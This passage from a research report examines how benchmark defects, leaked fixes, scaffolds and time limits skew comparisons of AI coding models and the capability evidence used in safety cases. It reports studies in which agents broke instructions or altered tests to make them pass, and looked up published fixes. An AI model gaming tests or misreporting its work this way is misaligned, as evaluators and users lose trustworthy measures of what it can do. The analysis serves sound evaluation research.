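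Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each had five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, half of them with a notice that a human auditor would review every change. The table shows how often each model broke the instructions to satisfy the tests:

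| Model | All attempts | Without audit notice | With audit notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 97% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark that counted passed tests would give both Claude models zero on these tasks and Gemini full marks. Chance can't explain this difference. Each model attempted each task six times, so GPT-5.6's 103 violations must cover at least 18 of the 20 tasks, while the Claude models had none on any task. If GPT-5.6 and the Claude models were equally prone to violations, a split that one-sided would happen less than once in 100,000 experiments. Qwen and DeepSeek differ by only five attempts, which could easily be chance.

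Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models broke the instructions in 280 further attempts. In the matching attempts without the sentence, the five non-Claude models had broken them 88% of the time. The whole spread between models therefore came from how each one handled an ambiguity that this sentence removed. The researchers added this condition, along with Gemini and Kimi, after their planned experiment, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

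The experiment had no version with sound tests, so it doesn't measure the models' ability, though the tasks are so simple that all seven models could presumably do them. The two experiments together also suggest that breaking the instructions isn't a stable family trait. Claude Opus 4.1 broke them about half the time in one experiment, and Opus 5.5 never did in the other, although the tasks and prompts were different. A correction estimated from one generation of Claude might therefore be wrong for the next.

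Most coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, hide their tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues hid theirs, pass rates on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. Nearly every model therefore fails a hidden test that contradicts the instructions. Models that are more willing to break instructions gain an advantage mainly when they can see the contradictory tests, get feedback from them or infer what they check. The METR tasks on which Claude models reportedly lost marks for stopping at a stated score met this condition, because the instructions told agents what the grader measured.

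### Leaked answers

A leak is a defect that raises scores. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent may find the fix online or in the project's history, which some containers include by mistake. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and the Composer models, measured how much this matters. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes runs in a standard environment and in a sealed one, which had no project history and allowed internet access only for downloading software packages. The second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, covers several programming languages. Where Cursor ran a model at several levels of reasoning effort, the table gives the range of its losses:

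| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard → sealed | Loss in points | Loss on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% → 73.0% | 14.1 | 3.8–9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1.6–5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | under 1 | 0.3–0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5–3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 1.1–3.4 |

Jain reports no significance tests. SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, so with one attempt at each, the standard error of a loss is between 2 and 3 points. The losses of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 differ by far more than chance would explain, while those of Composer and Opus 4.8 differ by about two standard errors, which is borderline. The clearest difference is therefore between two versions of Claude. On SWE-bench Multilingual, every GPT loss falls within the range of the Claude losses.

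Sealing the environment still changed the ranking a good deal. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort level on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to eighth. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, so Cursor had little to gain from publishing this result. But the size of the losses depends on the prompt, because agents looked for existing fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

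Counting how often agents look up answers overstates the effect on scores. An AI auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro relied on a retrieved fix. If the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks without the fix, sealing the environment would have lowered its score by about 55 points. The score fell by 14, so the model could apparently solve around three quarters of them anyway. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an unnamed frontier model that had copied published fixes on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Some of the drop in Cursor's runs may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

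Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models exploit leaks far more than older ones, but later evidence fits this less well. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs in Dan and colleagues' tests, while Opus 4.8 had found the published fix online in 57% of runs in Cursor's tests. The prompts and scaffolds may have differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models.

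Superconductor, a company that ranks coding agents, also found uneven effects. After it blocked access to solutions in project histories, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting fell from first place to eighth and Composer 2.5 from eighth to 16th. GPT-5.4 running in Codex had no contaminated runs to begin with. But Grok ran in Cursor's scaffold, so its fall can't be attributed to the model alone.

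Published scores now come from both sealed and unsealed environments. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Poolside, found all four of its agent benchmarks open to leaks and used patched versions. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions and warns that the official copies may remain unpatched. If one developer seals its environment and another doesn't, the first developer's model may look worse for that reason alone. A model like Opus 4.8 would score about 14 points lower on SWE-bench Pro in a sealed environment.

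### Reworded prompts

Rewording a sound question shows whether an evaluator's incidental choice of words favours some models. There is less evidence for this effect than for those of the other manipulations. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions left model rankings largely unchanged. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded prompts to test four models' decision-making and detected no reliable shift in any of them.

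*FormInv* (2026) reports larger differences among nine models on reworded mathematics problems. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o never failed and tied for first place, while Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and came seventh. When the rewording spelled out a definition, Sonnet came third with 6% failures and GPT-4o came seventh with 10%. But the samples are small. A rate of 16.7% would be four failures on 24 items, and a gap of four to zero would occur by chance about 11% of the time. *FormInv* advises against reading the reversals as a precise ordering.

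The wording of a grader's instructions may matter more. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested different wordings of the prompt given to language models that marked other models' answers. On one question-answering task, models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranged from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth. The rankings used 100 answers per task, so models with similar scores could swap places easily.

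### From models to families

No published experiment seems to have introduced several kinds of realistic defects into randomly chosen tasks and then compared several models from each family in the same scaffold. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assigned vague and full reports at random, but in that experiment they recorded whether models asked questions, not whether they solved the tasks. They also tested three Claude models and only one from each of the other families. Zhong and colleagues tested more OpenAI models, but the contradictions they used were more blatant than most faults that auditors find. There is strong evidence that a defect can lower individual models' scores by different amounts, but much weaker evidence that model family explains the difference.

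An experiment on families would need many models as well as many tasks. Suppose the losses of models within a family have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average losses of two families differ by 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the number of models needed in each family is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 5² ≈ 16,

even if each model attempts so many tasks that its own loss is known exactly. If some of the models are related, the number is higher.

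## Experiments with scaffolds, environments and time limits

A comparison between model families is often also a comparison between scaffolds, because evaluators tend to run each developer's models in that developer's own software. In the results published with Terminal-Bench 3.0, the GPT-5.6 models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and Grok 4.5 in Cursor's command-line tool. Model family and scaffold are confounded in such a comparison, meaning that the results alone can't separate their effects.

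Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, counted how often this happens in 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. Of 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have only one model. (The 111 include 34 runs that don't disclose their model, each of which Bulut counted as a separate one.)

### A formula for models, tasks and scaffolds

To separate these influences, write the log odds that model *m* in scaffold *s* passes task *j* as

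ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ<sub>m</sub> + γ<sub>s</sub> + π<sub>ms</sub> + *d*<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>mj</sub> + ω<sub>sj</sub>.

As before, θ is the model's ability and *d* is the task's easiness. The scaffold's general effect is γ, and π is the extra help or harm from pairing this model with this scaffold. δ is how much better or worse the model does on a particular task than its ability predicts, and ω is how much more or less the scaffold helps on that task than its general effect predicts. In a mixed logistic model, the analyst treats most of these terms as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each kind varies.

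A missing package that stops one scaffold on one task produces a large negative ω. A fault that affects all of a scaffold's tasks equally goes into γ, and a fault that makes a scaffold mishandle one developer's models on every task goes into π.

When each family runs only in its own scaffold, the data contain just the sum δ + ω for each task, and more runs can't divide it. The remedy is a crossed design, in which each model runs in each scaffold. Suppose two equally able models, A and B, pass a task 80% and 20% of the time in their own scaffolds. Three explanations fit those results equally well, but they predict different results when the models swap scaffolds:

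| Explanation | A in A's scaffold | B in B's scaffold | A in B's scaffold | B in A's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The container lacks a package B's scaffold needs | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Model B lacks a skill the task requires | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Model B fails only in B's scaffold | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, B's scaffold lowers both models' log odds on this task by about 2.8. If it lowers them by 0.3 on the other tasks, which serve as anchors, ω is −2.5.

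Detecting smaller effects takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 60% to 40% on one task, an evaluator needs about 95 attempts in each scaffold, such as five attempts by each of 19 models. Repeated attempts also help to distinguish a real interaction from luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a score based on one run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, therefore runs every model in every scaffold several times and separates the variation between repeated runs from the interaction.

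Published analyses of coding leaderboards use simpler formulas. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses only θ, γ and *d*. Bulut adds π and finds that it is needed to fit the data. Neither includes ω, so a missing package affects their estimates only through its average effect on a scaffold's score.

### How much scaffolds matter

Across all 166 SWE-bench runs, Bulut attributes 53% of the variance in agents' ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. The first two figures aren't reliable, because for most runs the data can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds are crossed, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, though the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard is better crossed, the model accounts for 88%, the scaffold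 for 8% and the pairing for 4%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, likewise found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

Scaffolds can still matter when the best models compete. The model's share is large because the leaderboards include both weak and strong models. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold effects have a standard deviation of about 0.47 in log odds, enough to move a pass rate from 50% to 62%. Frontier models often differ by much less than that. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. That is a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries span only 8.8.

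Liu and colleagues also tested nine interactions between models and scaffolds, and six were significant after correction. For example, the ranking of two scaffolds, Agentless and one from the company EPAM, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Nobody assigned models to scaffolds at random, though, and runs with the same model and scaffold labels can differ widely. EPAM's three runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. Faulty records can produce an interaction too. Bulut found two runs whose files contradicted their reported scores, including one whose files marked every problem as failed. Including these two runs would have raised the estimated variance of π more than fivefold.

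In the largest crossed experiment, *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code and trailed it by 3.0 in OpenClaw. Each combination ran only once, so chance accounts for some of these differences. The largest ones deserve particular caution because they were picked from hundreds of possible comparisons.

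A developer's own scaffold wasn't always the best for its models. All three GPT-5.6 models scored about two points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex. The experiment included no Claude or Gemini models, so it can't show whether they would score higher in their developers' scaffolds.

### Swapping scaffolds on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard for version 2.1 has six models that ran both in their developer's scaffold and in the neutral Terminus-2:

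| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus-2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Opus 4.8 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 12.6 points when each uses its developer's scaffold, but by only 0.2 points in Terminus-2. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, which is too small to explain that change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well in both scaffolds, so not all Gemini models share the problem.

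Buchanan and colleagues found larger effects with slightly older OpenAI models, and traced them mostly to time limits. When moved from Codex to Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 lost about 20 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost about 30. They then gave both scaffolds 32 times the normal time limit. The gap between scaffolds closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to about 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. These models were therefore able to do most of the work they had failed to do in Terminus-2, but had run out of time.

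In the formula, a slow scaffold has a negative ω on long tasks and an ω near zero on short ones. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) between families that use different scaffolds could flag the long tasks, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that one family is bad at long tasks.

Time limits affect some agents much more than others. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts ended 68% of the failed attempts in Claude Code but only 18% of those in Google's Gemini CLI. The two scaffolds ran different models, so these figures don't show that Claude Code itself is slower. They also exclude the roughly 27% of attempts that ended in infrastructure errors, which may not have been spread evenly across agents.

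### Whether a time limit is a defect

The argument for a fixed time limit is that every agent should take the same test. In Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers said that a leaderboard is useful only if it evaluates every entry equally. They had asked the makers of the coding agent OB-1 to resubmit their scores with the correct limits. The makers did, and OB-1 still came first. Speed also matters to users, who may not want to wait all day for a repair that another agent finishes in ten minutes.

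But equal time limits don't guarantee a fair comparison of ability. How long an agent takes depends on the model, the scaffold and the speed of the provider's servers, so a busy server can make a model run out of time on a task it could solve. An agent also can't pace itself if it doesn't know the limit, which is presumably why Terminal-Bench 3.0 discloses it.

Whether the limit is a defect therefore depends on the claim the score supports. A one-hour limit is part of what the benchmark measures if the claim is that an agent can do a task within an hour. But if the claim is that the agent can do the task at all, a limit that stops it halfway is a defect, and it penalises slow scaffolds more than fast ones. Buchanan and colleagues avoid choosing a single limit by plotting the share of tasks solved against the time allowed. A slow agent's curve rises later, while a less able agent's curve levels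 off lower.

Terminal-Bench has since moved towards measuring ability. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, a limit its maintainers chose after running the tasks with plenty of spare time and computing resources. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Even a generous limit can therefore disadvantage one model more than another from the same family.

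### Environments that fail in one scaffold

Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, Z.ai's corrected version of the benchmark, suggests how much a clash between scaffold and environment can lower scores. Z.ai changed the environments of all 89 tasks so that they would run properly with Claude Code. It installed `procps`, a package whose absence had crashed Claude Code, and limited the number of processor cores visible in one task, where parallel jobs had been using up the memory. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reports that the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, or by about five tasks.

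That figure doesn't show how much the fixes would have helped in another scaffold, but *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its own model, allows a rough comparison. It reports scores for Opus 4.5 of 57.9% in Claude Code and 59.3% in Terminus-2. The Claude Code score is the same as the one above, so those runs probably used the repaired environments. Opus 4.5 would therefore have scored 6.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus-2 before the fixes, and only 1.4 points lower after them. If the two sets of runs were otherwise comparable, the environments caused most of the apparent disadvantage of running Anthropic's model in Anthropic's scaffold.

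The same table shows that a change of scaffold can reorder other models. GLM-4.7 scored 41.0% in Terminus-2 and 32.8% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3% and 46.4%. GLM-4.7 was 1.7 points ahead in Terminus-2 and 13.6 points behind in Claude Code.

Repairs for one scaffold can also hurt the performance of other agents. Z.ai added a note to five tasks that the agent can't process images and shouldn't open images or PDFs directly. This may save a text-only model from a failed attempt, but it could stop a model that can read images from doing so. Terminal-Bench 2.1 makes no changes for particular scaffolds.

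*Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, 2026) describes a fault that affected all of SWE-bench when the Centre's researchers ran it in OpenHands. SWE-bench installs each project in a folder called `/testbed`, and its tests use that installation. OpenHands copied the files to `/workspace` and let the model edit the copy without reinstalling the project. The tests therefore ran on the unedited code, so even a perfect repair would have failed.

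The researchers found a workaround but give no figure for the problem's effect on scores. In the formula, the problem would lower γ for OpenHands on every task, so comparing tasks would not reveal it. They recommend checking a benchmark with the reference solution, which should always pass, and with an agent that does nothing, which should always fail. To catch this fault, an evaluator would have to apply the reference solution through the scaffold, because a solution placed directly in `/testbed` would pass.

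### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models under the same conditions. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 attempts in total, and they could compare two scaffolds on three of the benchmarks.

The clearest difference between families came from Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Using either scaffold for all models would therefore have favoured one family. On the other two benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a specialised scaffold with their own generalist one. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of SWE-bench problems, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results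 of scientific papers.

A scaffold can change scores a lot without biasing a comparison between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results in which the generalist scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% on SWE-bench Verified Mini and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points, but the smaller model o4-mini lost nearly 48.

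HAL's logs also contain faults that depend on the scaffold. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in about 40% of failed tasks. AssistantBench requires agents to return nothing if they can't find an answer, but the scaffold required them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader graded the explanation as an answer. OpenAI also stopped accepting a setting for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds that used it. A fault like that lowers π for those OpenAI models but not for Claude or Gemini. Kapoor and colleagues repaired the scaffolds, but an evaluator who missed the fault might have reported the failures as a lack of ability.

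Results on CORE-Bench Hard later showed how far a common scaffold can understate a model's ability. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model at 42.2% in the specialised scaffold and 33.3% in the generalist one. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a scaffold built on Claude Code, in which Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%, according to HAL's page *Claude Code*. HAL also corrected some grading errors by hand and then declared the benchmark solved, according to *CORE-Bench Hard*.

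### One scaffold for everyone or the best for each

Evaluators can run every model in one common scaffold or look for the best scaffold for each model. A common scaffold keeps one developer's better engineering from being mistaken for a better model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives this as one of HAL's motivations, since most models are never compared on the same benchmark in the same scaffold. Bulut's results suggest that a neutral scaffold usually measures models fairly. For 25 models, ability estimated from other scaffolds correlated at 0.95 with ability measured in Terminus-2. Even a correlation that high, across weak and strong models, allows errors of several points between close competitors.

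The argument for testing each model in its best scaffold is that people will use the model that way, and that a poor scaffold hides what it can do. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of tasks in Terminus-2 and 16.7% in its developer's scaffold. The developer's scaffold isn't always the best one, though. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for biological data analysis, Opus 4.5 scored 48.1% in its developer's scaffold, Claude Code, and 61.7% in a scaffold from another company, Latch.

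Searching for the best scaffold is also fair only if every family gets a similar search. All four models that HAL lists in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard are Claude models, so those results don't show how much Claude Code would have helped GPT-5. Trying more scaffolds raises the best score by chance, too. Suppose an evaluator tries one model in six equally good scaffolds and another in two, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the first model's best score will be about 1.9 points too high and the second's about 0.8. Choosing the scaffold on practice tasks and measuring the model on separate tasks removes this error, but not the advantage of a more thorough search.

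In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues chose a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on another. Compared with using the best single scaffold for all models, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points, although the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. A well-chosen common scaffold may therefore lower most models' scores only slightly, but the CORE-Bench results show that the drop can occasionally be very large.

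Evaluators can get the benefits of both approaches by reporting both scores and running some models in more than one scaffold. Bulut suggests running every new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Testing four developers' models in all four of their scaffolds and a neutral one, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, would take 8,900 attempts, compared with 1,780 if each model used only its own scaffold. Evaluators could reduce that number by swapping scaffolds only on tasks where one family does unexpectedly badly, using fresh runs so that a lucky or unlucky first result doesn't count twice. That would find a missing package, but not a fault that lowers the score on every task, like the one in OpenHands.

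## What differential defects do to capability comparisons in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. One common argument is that the system isn't capable enough to do serious harm, and the evidence usually includes benchmark scores. OpenAI uses such scores in its deployment and safety decisions. In its July 2026 report on its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can give "a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities".

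### How safety arguments use comparisons

Some arguments compare a model with a danger threshold. In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by surviving on their own and evading shutdown. It estimated that the newest model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it should have an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert that long. METR projected, on aggressive assumptions, that OpenAI's horizons would grow to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

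Other safety cases compare a new model with one that people already use. METR called Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had previously cleared of the same dangers. In June, METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore didn't believe that the model had reached "Critical", the highest risk level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

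A third kind of argument is that a model trails the frontier by some number of months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots success on cyber and autonomy tasks against models' release dates. On a chart like that, the lag is the horizontal distance between two models with the same score. METR's projection for Codex-Max also allowed for a lag between the public model and OpenAI's private frontier, since OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release.

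With time horizons, one can calculate a lag directly. If horizons double every *D* months, a model with horizon *h* trails one with horizon *H* by

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*h*).

With a doubling time of four months, a model with half the leader's horizon is four months behind.

### Which errors are dangerous

An error is dangerous if it makes a model look safer than it is, and which errors do that depends on the argument:

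| Argument | Dangerous defects |
|---|---|
| The model is below a threshold | Those that lower its score |
| The model is no more capable than a released one | Those that lower its score more than the released model's, or raise the released model's score more |
| The model trails the frontier by some months | Those that lower its score more than the leader's, or raise the leader's score more |

A defect that takes five points off every model is dangerous for the threshold argument and harmless for a simple comparison of two scores. (For refusal scores the directions reverse, because there a higher score looks safer.)

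Inflated baselines are easy to overlook because people tend to think of an inflated score as a false alarm. Suppose that without leaks, a released model would score 60% and a new one 70%. If the released model finds leaked answers and scores 68%, while the new one runs in a sealed environment and scores 70%, the new model looks only slightly more capable. People may have used the released model for a year without serious harm, but because its true score is 60%, that record is weak evidence about the safety of a model that scores 70%. Cursor found leaks this uneven when it sealed the environment for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

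### How wrong a score gap can be

Let *d* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are defective. Let *s* be a model's pass rate on the sound tasks, and *q* the pass rate it would have on the defective ones if somebody repaired them. The model's true score is (1 − *d*)*s* + *dq*, so the true gap between models A and B is

(1 − *d*)(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + *d*(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>).

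The results on the sound tasks give the first term. If an analyst assumes nothing about the defective tasks, each *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 1. The true gap therefore lies within *d* of the first term.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 of its 89 tasks, so *d* is about 31 points. Suppose A passes 50 of the 61 sound tasks and B passes 44. The sound tasks contribute 6/89, or about 7 points, to A's lead, and the true gap could be anywhere from 25 points in B's favour to 38 points in A's. An analyst could be certain that A is ahead only if A passed at least 29 more sound tasks than B.

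Further assumptions narrow the range. If the two models' pass rates on the repaired tasks would differ by at most 20 points, the bound shrinks from 31 points to about 6. An analyst could also assume that every original pass on these tasks was deserved. If both models passed 14 of the 28 defective tasks, each could then gain at most 14 from repairs, and the bound falls to 16 points. But several repairs lowered pass rates, so some of the original passes probably weren't deserved.

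Buchanan and colleagues observed much smaller shifts after the repair, at most 12 points for any agent. The worst case requires one model to solve every repaired task and the other to solve none, which is very unlikely for two models of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.6, the clearest case of an uneven effect, scored about 7 points higher than its old score predicted. Frontier models are often only a few points apart, so a 7-point shift could reverse many comparisons.

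The bound also assumes that the auditors found every defect. The audit of PHYBench, the physics benchmark, removed 13 of 100 questions, which would suggest a *d* of 0.13, or 13 points. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol disappeared, probably because of a fault in the grader, which scored all 100 questions. If a fault in the grader or the scaffold could affect every task, *d* is 1 and the bound is useless.

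### METR's review of spurious failures

METR has checked how much defects affect its own time horizons. In August 2025, it estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. It also read failed runs to find spurious failures, which are those caused by a fault in the task or its environment. Without these failures, the horizon was 2 hours 41 minutes, or 18% longer.

METR did something similar for Codex-Max, reading many of the runs that an earlier version of the model had failed and identifying seven problematic tasks. Some assumed that the agent had tools it lacked, and others were ambiguous. Excluding the seven tasks raised Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, and METR concluded that it wasn't underestimating Codex-Max relative to GPT-5.

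This is the right check for a claim of incremental improvement, and few evaluators publish one. But both models come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether the seven tasks would penalize Claude or Gemini models more or less than OpenAI's. The size of the correction also depends on which model's failures the reviewers read. GPT-5 gained 18% when METR reviewed GPT-5's failures and 28% when it dropped the tasks it had identified from Codex-Max's failures. METR calls the procedure highly biased because it covers only failed runs.

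Other developers' models don't seem to have public corrections of this kind. For every new model, METR adjusts the scaffold to fix spurious failures on its practice tasks, repairs tasks that break during the main run, and has people review suspected cheating. But its results page has no second set of horizons that excludes spurious failures, so nobody outside METR can tell whether excluding them would have raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 5% or 50%.

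Comparing a corrected figure with an uncorrected one can be seriously misleading. GPT-5's corrected time horizon is 2 hours 41 minutes, and Codex-Max's uncorrected one is 2 hours 42 minutes. Comparing these two would suggest that OpenAI had made no progress, but the gain is about 18% when both figures are corrected or both are uncorrected.

Defective tasks also limit how long a horizon the suite can measure. METR constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent whose score on each task is the best that any real agent achieved. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks. Both figures are too high, because the composite benefits from every agent's lucky runs, but the difference suggests that a few bad tasks could hide a good deal of a very strong model's ability.

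### A new task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of about 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has about 230. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the old estimates relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, and newer models needed longer ones. METR also dropped some flawed tasks and moved the evaluation to different software, called Inspect. The same models got new horizons:

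| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 6 min | −33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 min | 11 min | −42% |
| o1-preview | 22 min | 19 min | −14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 min | 20 min | −33% |
| o1 | 41 min | 38 min | −7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h 0 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +17% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
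| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 57 min | +37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

(METR's list of results for the old suite differs slightly from its original reports, most noticeably for Codex-Max.)

Switching to the new suite mostly lowered weak models' horizons and raised strong models' horizons. Among the stronger models, OpenAI's gained more than Anthropic's. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one. If horizons double every four months, GPT-5's lag behind Opus 4.5 falls from 4.3 months to 2.3. A safety case that relied on a lag of at least four months would therefore have passed on the old suite and failed on the new one.

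This isn't evidence that defects in the old suite held OpenAI's models back. The new tasks may draw on skills at which OpenAI's models are better, and METR changed the tasks and software together, so the totals don't show the effect of either change alone. The pattern also rests on only six models, and chance could explain part of it. METR (2026), a note by one of the researchers behind the time horizon work, says that a single horizon has typically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are a bit less uncertain, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Even so, the note says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and it accepts that some features of the benchmark will favour or disfavour particular models.

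### Choices in the statistical model

Time horizons also depend on how the analyst turns passes and failures into a number of hours. METR's formula for the log odds that a model completes a task is

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β(ln *h* − ln *t*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a human expert, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had made all the curves too shallow, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

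METR then examined other reasonable analysis choices. One result shows that a defect can raise a model's horizon by making the model fail. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

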